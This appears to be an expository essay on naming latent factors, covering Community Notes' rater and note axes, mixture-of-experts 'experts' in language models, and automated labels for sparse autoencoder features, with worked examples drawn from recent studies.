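The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for American users of what was then Twitter. An early version recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse such a rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that Twitter's own researchers developed to replace it. They trained it on about 161,000 ratings from 7,544 people. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

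r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- r is the predicted rating, where 1 means "helpful", 0.5 "somewhat helpful" and 0 "not helpful".
- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for people who find most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's general helpfulness, after the model has allowed for who rated it.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a single axis. Their product raises the prediction when both have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.

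Suppose μ is 0.2, and two raters each have a leniency of 0.1 and are at 0.5 and −0.5 on the axis. Note A has i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.6. The model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 from the first rater and 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from the second. Note B has i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0.1, so the predictions are 0.85 and 0.75. A film or shopping site that used this model would show the first rater note A, because its predicted rating is higher (0.9 against 0.85). Community Notes compares i_n with a threshold that is the same for all readers, so note B has the better chance of publication because its i_n is higher.

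Training minimises the squared errors of the predictions plus a penalty on large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for μ, i_u and i_n as for f. Suppose a new note has ratings only from people at f_u = 1, who all like it. Raising i_n by 0.1 changes the predictions as much as raising f_n by 0.1, but adds a larger penalty. If nothing else changes, the fit therefore puts five-sixths of the increase into f_n. The note's general helpfulness, i_n, stays low until people on the other side like it too.

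### From "viewpoint" to "ideology"

The formula contains nothing about politics. The term f_u · f_n is trained only to help predict ratings, so f will reflect whatever divides the raters most. The signs of f_u and f_n are also arbitrary.

Wojcik and colleagues say they had no information about raters' beliefs. They put "viewpoint" in quotation marks when they introduce the term, but drop them when they explain the formula. Their evidence about politics came from a survey in which Twitter users judged notes and reported their political affiliation. The notes selected by the model did better than those selected by a supermajority vote at appearing helpful to people of different affiliations. This is good evidence about the selected notes but weaker evidence about f, because the survey did not compare any rater's position with that rater's politics. A model that separated good notes from bad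 ones could have passed the same test even if its f meant something other than politics.

Outside writers then used stronger words. According to the online explainer *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm "automatically identifies an ideological spectrum" as it fits the ratings. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) likewise say that the system infers a "latent ideological dimension", and they also tested whether it does.

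### A check against party politics

Testing the name requires a measure of politics that does not come from the ratings. X does not publicly link raters to their accounts, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti couldn't look up a rater's politics. They compared each note's f_n with the politics of the person whose post it was attached to:

1. In each country, they collected accounts that follow at least three members of parliament, and placed accounts and politicians in a space where accounts lie close to the politicians they follow. The direction that best explains who follows whom is the country's main political divide on X.
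2. They used the Global Party Survey, in which experts rate political parties, to find two more directions in this space. One runs from left to right. The other measures anti-elite rhetoric, meaning criticism of elites and institutions.
3. They fitted the Community Notes model to 133.2 million ratings from before March 2025 and measured how well an author's position predicted whether the notes on their posts had mostly positive or mostly negative f_n.

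A note that corrects a left-wing post tends to please right-leaning raters. In this fit, right-leaning raters have positive f_u, so notes on left-wing posts should have positive f_n. 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members of the US Congress had positive f_n, and 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members had negative f_n.

For other accounts the prediction was less accurate but still good. The usual score for such predictions, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The main political divide had an average AUC of 0.81 across 13 countries. Six of them show how the two named scales compare:

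| Country | Main political divide | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 |
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

"Left–right" is a good name for f in France, but "attitude to elites" would be better in Argentina. In Brazil neither scale does as well as the main divide, and even the two together reach only 0.767, so f must also reflect something that neither scale measures. The three American figures are identical, probably because with only two parties to place on each scale, every scale puts accounts in the same order. We therefore cannot tell from the American data whether f follows left and right or attitudes to elites, even though the United States has more notes than any other country. "Main political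 divide" is a vaguer name, but it fits the 13 countries best overall.

The external scales are themselves partly latent factors. The data on who follows whom leave the axes free to rotate, so the expert survey is used to fix them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the left–right scale against users' profiles, which a language model had labelled "left" or "right". The order was reversed in Poland. They explain that the survey's left–right questions are mainly about economics, and that Law and Justice, a right-wing Polish party, supports several left-wing economic policies. The reversal does not affect the AUC test, because the sign of f is arbitrary, but it shows that "left–right" needs interpretation even on the scale used as the standard.

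Other evidence supports a political reading. Across 109 American news outlets, the average f_u of the people who cited an outlet in their notes had a correlation of 0.74 with an independent rating of the outlet's political bias, even though the model isn't given a note's author or sources. The sign of f also means the same thing in every country studied. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to people who rate notes from more than one country. For example, 59.6% of those who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one. The model is fitted once to all countries' ratings, so each rater gets one position.

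The check covers only authors who follow politicians, so it gives little evidence of what f means for notes on non-political topics, such as football rumours. However, political posts received about three-quarters of all ratings. The check also leaves out deleted posts, and authors had deleted 33.4% of the posts that received a published note, compared with 15.1% of the others.

If f follows the main political divide, notes on divisive subjects should rarely reach the threshold, because their ratings will mostly go into f_n and leave i_n low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found this pattern around four elections. In the United States in 2024, 6.9% of election notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gaps in Britain, France and Germany were smaller but in the same direction. Among American notes about scams and fraud, 39% earned that status. People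 may also write worse notes about elections, which would lower the election figure. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the model will keep the most polarising notes below the threshold whether or not they are accurate. They add that the five-to-one penalty is arbitrary, and that changing it could change how many notes seem to have broad support.

### Counting the dimensions

The 13-country study took X's single axis as given. X says it keeps f to one number "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. In *Two Fault Lines*, a preprint from September, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one number is enough. They fitted the basic model with two numbers per rater and two per note, so the last term becomes f_u1 × f_n1 + f_u2 × f_n2. Their main dataset, from June 2026, had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people.

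Adding dimensions, like adding clusters, never makes the best fit worse, so Andreou and Sirivianos held out 2% of the ratings and measured the error on those. They used the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

| Dimensions in f | Error, July 2026 data (55.7 million ratings) | Error, June 2026 data (212.9 million ratings) |
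|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | not completed |

On the July data, the second dimension reduced the error by 0.0185, about a quarter of the first dimension's reduction. Across five random splits of the data, the second dimension's reduction ranged from 0.015 to 0.030. The third dimension reduced the error by only 0.0008. X keeps only its newest data release online, and the June ratings disappeared before Andreou and Sirivianos had tested three dimensions on them. The researchers leave open whether a weak third dimension exists.

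A more familiar way to count dimensions, by how much of the variance each one accounts for, would have given the wrong answer. In the June fit, the first dimension accounted for 57.4% of the variance in the notes' positions and the second for 42.6%, which makes the second look almost as important as the first. To test this measure, Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings. Every rater still rated the same notes, but the values were assigned at random, so nobody had a consistent viewpoint. The two-dimensional model still split the variance 50/50. Noise varies about equally in every direction, so two dimensions fitted to it will each account for about half the variance.

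On the shuffled data, the error on held-out ratings was 0.0002 higher than with no dimensions. With three dimensions on the real July data, the shares were also similar (36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%), although the third dimension hardly helped prediction. The parallel analysis that Preacher and MacCallum used to correct Tom Swift's factor analysis also guards against noise, but a dimension fitted to noise cannot pass a held-out test just by absorbing variance.

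### Predicting COVID ratings from other subjects

A second dimension might improve prediction by recording a note's subject, or how much people argue over it, rather than anything like a viewpoint. The held-out test cannot rule this out because it hides only individual ratings, and every note and rater still appears in the training data.

Andreou and Sirivianos therefore removed all the notes they had classified as being about COVID and vaccines or about Ukraine and Russia. They learned the raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other subjects, then held those positions fixed. For each removed subject, they used half the ratings to estimate its notes' positions and predicted the other half.

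| Subject left out | Error with no dimensions | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

For both subjects, the second dimension helped more than the first. Shuffling the second coordinates among the raters removed the benefit. Someone's ratings of notes about guns or the climate therefore help predict how they will rate a note on vaccines, beyond what the first dimension predicts. A subject label couldn't provide this information, because the raters' positions came from other subjects. A measure of controversy couldn't provide it either, because it doesn't distinguish the people who will like a note from those who won't.

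Together with the held-out comparison, this is strong evidence that raters disagree in at least two ways. The evidence does not depend on how anyone names or rotates the axes.

### "Left/right" and "institutional trust"

To name the dimensions, Andreou and Sirivianos first had to choose a rotation. They put the first axis where the notes' positions vary most and the second at right angles to it. When they resampled the notes 400 times, the first axis moved by only about 0.14 degrees. So the rule gives almost the same answer each time, but that does not make its axes the ones along which people form opinions. They then sorted notes into ten subjects by keyword, which covered 21% of the notes, and looked at the average positions. Seven of the ten were:

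| Subject | Average on first axis | Average distance from zero on first axis | Average on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | +0.077 | 0.307 | −0.195 |
| COVID and vaccines | +0.212 | 0.438 | −0.194 |
| Climate | +0.127 | 0.483 | −0.086 |
| Elections | −0.002 | 0.495 | −0.047 |
| Scams and fraud | −0.003 | 0.267 | −0.046 |
| Guns | −0.065 | 0.431 | −0.034 |
| Immigration | +0.039 | 0.530 | −0.025 |

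Andreou and Sirivianos call the first axis left/right politics because subjects such as immigration, elections and climate divide raters strongly along it. But guns and immigration, both standard partisan subjects in the United States, have averages on opposite sides of zero. They acknowledge that the axis does not match a single familiar division between left and right.

This weakens the name less than it seems to, because a note's position depends partly on whose post it corrects. Suppose every immigration note sat at either +0.53 or −0.53. If 54% were on the positive side, the average would be about +0.04, close to the real one. If notes on immigration corrected slightly more posts from one party, and notes on guns slightly more from the other, the averages would have opposite signs even on a perfect left–right axis. Notes on immigration, elections and guns spread out almost entirely along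 the first axis, which is better evidence for the name. The 13-country check also supports it, although it tested the single number in a one-dimensional model, which is not exactly the same as the first number in a two-dimensional one.

Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis "institutional trust". They suggest that people disagree about whether to believe official and scientific sources, as well as about politics, on Ukraine and COVID, the two subjects furthest from zero on this axis. The reading is plausible, but the same caution about averages applies. Elections are also about as close to zero as scams are, though a reader might expect them to lie far out on an axis of trust, because many election disputes are about whether officials counted the votes honestly.

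Andreou and Sirivianos give two further reasons for the name "trust". First, people's positions on the second axis correlate with those of the notes they write (0.36). This would be likely whatever the axis stood for, so it is not evidence for "trust" over another name. Second, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's single number partly aligned with anti-elite attitudes, as one would expect if it also reflected a second axis of trust. This is more relevant, but the alignment was close to chance in Brazil and weak in France, and in the American data it could not be distinguished from alignment with left and right.

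The COVID and Ukraine test does not clearly confirm the name. Trust in institutions should carry over from one subject to another, but the test's second axis is not clearly the same as the main fit's "institutional trust" axis. Its correlation was 0.26 with that axis and −0.26 with the left/right axis. Because the signs are arbitrary, it resembled both equally, and it shared only about 7% of its variance with each. The first axis carried over better, with a correlation of 0.63. The true match could be closer, because the test used fewer and noisier data and its two dimensions were so similar in size that the rotation was poorly determined. Andreou and Sirivianos say the test shows that a second dimension carries over between subjects, but not that this dimension is institutional trust.

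Other interpretations of the second axis are still possible. Among people with at least 50 ratings, it is weakly related to leniency and to how extreme someone is on the first axis, which together explain 9.6% of its variance. X's grouping of raters by region, country or language explains 7.1% when taken alone. Notes in Greek script are also further from zero on the second axis than notes in general, at an average distance of 0.458 against 0.307. None of these accounts for most of the axis, but each could be part of what has been labelled "trust". The most active 1% of raters also supplied 23.1% of the ratings, so the axis may describe their disagreements better than other people's.

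A direct test would compare raters' positions with their answers to questions about trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos had no such answers, but X could ask its contributors. Outside researchers could at least repeat the comparison with post authors' anti-elite scores, using only the second axis.

### Notes that cross one divide and not the other

A note's position on the second dimension is related to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on the first dimension, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from zero on the second. X had published 71.5% of the group closest to zero and 11.7% of the group furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes far from zero on the second dimension get fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes notes with few ratings. Without the minimum, the figures were 45.8%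 and 2.7%.

Andreou and Sirivianos do not attribute this gap to X's single axis. They fitted the June ratings with one dimension and again with two, and compared the notes' general helpfulness, i_n, on which the publication rule depends. In the one-dimensional fit, i_n fell from 0.793 in one extreme group to 0.581 in the other, and in the two-dimensional fit it fell from 0.801 to 0.563. Both comparisons were made before applying any minimum number of ratings. If X added a second axis but kept its present rule, most of these notes would still go unpublished. X also withholds notes with a large f_n, but that rule is unlikely to explain the gap, since these notes have a smaller f_n than average in the one-dimensional fit.

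A small example shows why the extra axis makes so little difference. It has four raters, one at each combination of +1 and −1 on the two axes, and leaves out leniency and penalties. All four rate note C as helpful (1). Only the two at +1 on the second axis rate note D as helpful, and the other two give it a 0. With one axis, the model predicts 0.5 for D from every rater, because D averages 0.5 on both political sides. With two axes, it predicts 0.5 + 0.5 × (position on the second axis), which matches all four ratings. In both versions, the part of the prediction that is the same for every rater is 1 for C and 0.5 for D, and X uses that part to choose notes.

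The one-dimensional model cannot distinguish a note that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters like and the other half reject, so it does not reveal why D scored low. Someone who reads f as "viewpoint" might conclude that D had failed to win support across viewpoints in general, when it had equal support from both political sides. Some of the real notes in this position may also be less helpful, but we cannot determine how many from the ratings alone.

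Whether X should publish such notes depends on what it counts as agreement. Requiring support from both ends of both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either axis would be looser. The second axis has no obvious sides, because active raters are spread continuously along it rather than forming two separate peaks as they do on the first. The choice also depends on whether the second axis is named correctly. If it does measure trust in institutions, publishing a note that only one end supports would mean siding with people who trust official sources or with people who don't. If it partly reflects region or language, the same note may only need more raters from elsewhere.

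## "Experts" in mixture-of-experts models: a name given before training

Engineers call the parts of a mixture-of-experts language model "experts" before training starts, whereas topics and mutational signatures are named after they are found. The name leads people to expect that each expert will master a subject, so they look inside the trained model to find out which one. Researchers disagree about whether the experts specialize by subject.

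### How a router picks experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, the list of activations that represents it. In an ordinary model, all tokens pass through the same network. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks side by side, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Developers can therefore add parameters without a matching increase in computation. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and uses four per token.

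A small component called the router chooses the experts. It computes

s = Ph

where h is the token's hidden state, P is a table with one row of learned numbers per expert, and s is the list of scores. Suppose h is (2, 1) and three experts have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their scores are 2, 1 and 3. If the model uses two experts per token, it picks the third and the first. A standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the layer's output is 0.67 times the third expert's output plus 0.24 times the first's.

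Training adjusts the router and the experts together so that the model predicts the next token better. Developers usually also push the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise it may send nearly all of them to a few experts. Neither goal involves subjects such as medicine or law, so an expert may end up handling algebra, commas, or a mixture that has no name.

Developers could make the router follow human categories, but this may not improve the model. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, compared assigned categories with a learned division in a small model that redraws sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. With five experts, one per category, the reconstruction error was about 16.6. When the router learned its own division, the error was lowest with seven experts, at about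 15.7. The learned division still correlated with the categories at 0.80. One likely reason for the difference is that people draw some cats as a whole body and others as just a face, which can look much like a human one.

### McDermott's G0034

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned his fellow AI researchers about names like "expert", which he called "wishful mnemonics". His examples were UNDERSTAND and GOAL, names programmers gave to code they hoped would understand something or pursue a goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his remedy, which is for the researcher to rename the main loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. Until he can, a researcher who uses the name "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he needs to show. Ireson-Paine, in a summary also titled *Artificial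 Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, adds that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

The name "expert" has even less support than the name McDermott's researcher gave to a loop, because the researcher had written the loop and could read it line by line, while an expert's weights are set by training. We can still apply McDermott's test by calling an expert N17 and asking what evidence would lead someone who had never heard the word "expert" to conclude that N17 specialises in anything.

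In 2024 the French company Mistral looked for experts that specialised by topic in its Mixtral model and saw no obvious patterns. Developers of other models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, later reported that texts from different fields do use noticeably different experts. Three papers from 2026 try to explain these findings.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. Because the router is a linear map, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues express this as a bound:

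‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Here Π keeps only the main directions of the hidden states, and ‖PΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference along those directions. The last term covers the other directions and is small if the hidden states have only small components along them. If the router at most doubles a difference, two hidden states that are 0.1 apart get scores no more than 0.2 apart, plus that small remainder. Scores this close usually select the same experts, although two nearly tied experts can still swap places.

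Very different hidden states can still get the same scores, so the bound doesn't hold in reverse. A router that turns thousands of numbers into 32 scores must discard many differences between tokens. For example, if the third entry in every row of P is zero, the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) get identical scores.

Wang and colleagues checked this on five pretrained models, using pairs of tokens from 16 web texts. The models in the paper include gpt-oss-20b, Moonlight, Trinity Mini, Ling-mini and ERNIE 4.5. In all five, similar hidden states got similar scores, while dissimilar ones got either similar or dissimilar scores. The researchers also compared 100 whole texts from the web and 100 about mathematics. Texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts, and a web text and a mathematical text were usually less alike than two texts of the same kind. This explains why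 people who compare texts on different subjects find that the texts use different experts.

The abstract describes similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. The results support only sufficiency, since dissimilar hidden states sometimes used the same experts. The bound doesn't rule out subject specialists, because a linear router could send all mathematical tokens to one expert if their hidden states were similar to each other and unlike those of other tokens. The case against subject labels therefore depends on three further experiments.

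Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both divided by the number on either, so two lists of eight with six in common overlap by 6/10, or 60%. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as one model's solutions to different problems. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped far more. The choice of experts depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. But every text was about mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics as a whole has experts of its own.

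In the second experiment, Ling-mini received pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair while reading them. Once it began to answer, its use of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

In the third, gpt-oss-20b read a very hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, and its later layers used almost identical experts for both. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that the model had used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on texts that included answers. An analyst who looked only at prompts would have concluded that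 the 20 experts hardly mattered. ERNIE 4.5 didn't show a comparable effect, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the effect in gpt-oss-20b comes from the fixed way in which it begins its answers.

### Preprocessor directives and spices

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that the search for experts' subjects has failed because people expected one subject per expert. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than the 8 to 128 experts in a typical layer, so each expert has to handle several. If one expert handled anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, "medicine" would be a good label. But Lasy and colleagues argue that experts mostly handle unrelated categories, a pattern they call superposed specialisation.

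They give two reasons to expect this. Categories that seldom occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also spread a single subject across experts. If a small batch of training texts is mostly about mathematics, the router must send mathematical tokens to every expert to keep the load even. Wang and colleagues use algebra to reach a related conclusion, that the router balances the load by learning to ignore whatever the hidden states have in common.

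The scattering argument holds only if a batch covers few subjects. OLMoE's batches had four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects. Some developers, though, balance the load over smaller pieces of a batch.

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for the fine-grained categories. For each expert, they found the 20 features that did most to get it selected. A language model described each feature, and k-means grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single narrow subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equally large clusters would fall into an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6.

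These numbers rule out experts with one narrow subject, but a broad subject could easily span several clusters. An expert for mathematics might have features for fractions, Greek letters and the word "theorem", and k-means could put each in a different cluster. The random figure is also too high if some clusters are much larger than others, as they often are, because random choices would fall into the same large clusters more often. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a fairer comparison and show how much of the apparent order, if any, is left.

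Lasy and colleagues also had a language model describe each expert from 45 of its features. Some of the descriptions combine seemingly unrelated subjects. One expert responds to "C/C++ preprocessor directives", which are instructions in program code, and to "spices and herbs". Another responds to medical conditions and electronic components.

A second language model then used the descriptions to predict which experts had handled tokens in new texts. Lasy and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if most of the predicted cases are real and most of the real cases are found. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a simple list of each expert's most frequent tokens. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so the descriptions are informative, but they omit or misstate much. In one gpt-oss-20b run with a similar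 score, only 47% of the positive predictions were correct.

Herbst and colleagues used a different method and reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. But half of their test cases were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' stricter test, the Herbst method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the earlier Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal texts and program code. A few experts received several times their expected share of one collection, but most received each collection at or below its overall rate. Reporting only the few striking experts would give a very different picture of the model.

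### An expert that "handles mathematics"

An invented example shows how a subject label can fit the routing figures and still be wrong. Suppose a layer has 32 experts, uses four per token, and processes a million tokens, of which 100,000 come from mathematical texts. Expert N17 receives 30,000 of the mathematical tokens and 95,000 of the others:

| | Tokens in the sample | Tokens sent to N17 | Share sent to N17 |
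|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical texts | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| Other texts | 900,000 | 95,000 | 10.6% |
| All texts | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 12.5% |

Mathematical tokens are nearly three times as likely as other tokens to go to N17. An analyst looking for the mathematics expert would probably stop investigating here and label it "handles mathematics". The same pattern would appear in new texts, so a held-out test of the routing would support the label.

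But 76% of the tokens that N17 receives come from other texts. Suppose the analyst reads these and finds that most are brackets, from program code, football tables and footnotes, and that most of N17's mathematical tokens are brackets too. Mathematical writing contains many brackets, so the label "handles brackets" would fit both rows of the table. It would also explain why N17 receives no tokens from "seven times eight" written in words.

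Even "handles brackets" describes only what N17 receives. To find out what N17 does with a bracket, the analyst has to change N17 and observe the model's output. If the model without N17 leaves brackets unclosed but still adds and multiplies correctly, "handles mathematics" was wrong. If it makes mistakes only in arithmetic, the label was right, although the table did not contain the evidence for it. If the output stays the same, the test shows little about N17, because another expert may be compensating for its absence.

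### Labels that survive interventions

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) ran tests of this kind on a model they designed for the purpose. It has eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Each expert only measures how far the hidden state points along one direction and adds a multiple of a second direction. The router places tokens and experts in a shared space and, for each token, picks the experts whose positions, called centroids, are closest to it in angle.

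An expert always writes along the same direction, so Ternovtsii and Bilak could list the words that this direction makes more likely and label the expert from the list. One expert's list includes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's includes London, Paris, Berlin and Rome. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning. But when they read the top ten words for all 8,192 experts, only about 15% were clear specialists, and 65% were moderately mixed. The design guarantees each expert a single output direction, but that direction can make several unrelated groups of words more likely.

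They then intervened by steering the routing towards an expert, blocking an expert, or overwriting its output direction, and measured the probability of words in the category given in that expert's label.

| Intervention | Category | Change in the probability of its words |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the expert | time | +321% (median of 44 prompts) |
| Steer towards the expert | geography | +56% (median of 39 prompts) |
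| Block the expert | time | −33.7% |
| Block the expert | geography | −23.2% |
| Block the expert | numbers | −0.0% |
| Block the expert | connecting words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Overwrite its output | geography | −45.8% |

The largest figures are the hardest to interpret because steering moves the token's position in the routing space, which changes the scores of every expert in the layer. The 321% is therefore not the effect of one expert alone. Results also varied widely by category, and steering towards a "social" expert raised the probability of its words by only 3%.

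Blocking or overwriting a single expert gives good support to the labels "time" and "geography". The near-zero results for the number and connecting-word experts don't refute their labels, because the router rarely chose these experts for the test prompts, and blocking an unused expert changes nothing. The same problem weakens the control, in which blocking a random expert had no effect, because an expert picked at random from 1,024 would seldom be in use. Blocking a different expert that the router had chosen for the same prompt would be a harder test.

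These results may not carry over to ordinary models. The test model has at most 84 million parameters, compared with about 20 billion in gpt-oss-20b, and was trained only on Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak make no claim about larger models or ordinary experts without further tests. They found comparable steering effects with a standard linear router, so the unusual router is probably not essential, but the simple experts may be. An expert in gpt-oss-20b is a full network whose output can point in many directions depending on the token, so no single list of words can describe it. If one expert handles both preprocessor directives and spices, researchers would have to test its effect on each.

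## Machine-written labels for features inside language models

Ternovtsii and Bilak could label each expert from a list of words because they had built the experts to be simple. Researchers who study ordinary language models usually label the features of sparse autoencoders. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a sparse autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features. Nobody can read the examples for that many. Language models therefore write most of the labels, much as they do for clusters in Clio, and also grade them. Researchers call this automated interpretability.

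The method dates from 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label individual neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. That year, Jing Huang and colleagues showed that a label with a high score may still fail to predict what happens when someone changes the neuron. Researchers have since moved from neurons to features, but most scores still measure only how well a label predicts where a feature fires.

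### From examples to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the method that several later studies build on. It has four steps:

1. The researchers run a language model and its sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature fires, meaning that its activation is above zero.
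2. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, highlight the tokens responsible and list the strength of each activation.
3. A second language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads these passages and writes a short label.
4. A scorer, which is also a language model, receives the label and other passages, and predicts where the feature fires.

The scorer stands in for a reader who has only the label. In simulation scoring, the method Bills and colleagues used, it predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the predictions pₜ:

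r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. In detection scoring, the scorer sees whole passages and answers only whether the feature fires in each. Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

A scorer that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average. Detection takes less compute than simulation and is more lenient, because the scorer doesn't have to find the exact word that makes the feature fire. In a third method, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked and the scorer judges whether they fit the label.

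Both scores can be high for a label that covers a small part of what a feature does. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on "refund", at strength 2 on "retreat", "relapse" and "regression", and at 0 on six other words, perhaps because it tracks a return to an earlier state. A labelling model that sees only the strongest examples writes "refunds", and the scorer then predicts 10 for "refund" and 0 for the other nine words. The correlation is 84/√(86.4 × 90), or 0.95, although the label misses three of the four words on which the feature fires. Strong activations dominate a correlation, so missing the weak ones lowers it only slightly.

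For detection, suppose the feature fires in 200 passages and 50 of them are about refunds, including the 20 with the strongest activations. If the test consists of those 20 passages and 20 silent ones, the scorer can get all 40 right, for a score of 1. If the test includes all 200 firing passages, the scorer accepts only the 50 about refunds, and the score falls to ½ (0.25 + 1), or 0.625.

Paulo and colleagues found this problem in real features. Labels written from only the top-activating examples were often concise and accurate for those examples, but failed to capture the weaker ones. Showing the labelling model a wider range of examples helped, though the labels sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. When the researchers sampled evenly across all levels of activation strength, some labels became too broad to be informative.

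Test sets also contain a far higher share of passages that make a feature fire than ordinary text does. According to Paulo and colleagues, a feature fires in fewer than 0.01% of passages. Suppose a scorer using a label accepts 95% of the passages that make the feature fire and 5% of those that don't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. In a million ordinary passages, of which 100 make the feature fire, the scorer would accept 95 of those 100 and about 50,000 others, so only about one in 500 accepted passages would make the feature fire.

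### Neuronpedia and the labels' later users

Most people who use these labels have never run the procedure and get them from Neuronpedia, a public website that started in 2023 and covers the features of many open-weight models. Each feature has a page that shows its label and scores next to passages in which it fires. Visitors can search the labels by keyword, and programs can fetch them in bulk. Visitors to a feature's page can compare the label with the passages, but someone who sees the label in a table elsewhere usually can't.

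Tatsat and Shater (2026) use labels cautiously in some parts of *Beyond the Black Box* and less cautiously in others. They work at the bank Barclays, and their paper is about agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps and can call outside tools, such as a price lookup or a program that sends email. They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on sparse autoencoder features. Before each step, one probe predicts whether the agent needs a tool and the other predicts how risky the next tool call will be. A language model labelled the most influential features from their top-activating examples. In an appendix, Tatsat and Shater call these labels "brief interpretability anchors" and say they use Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

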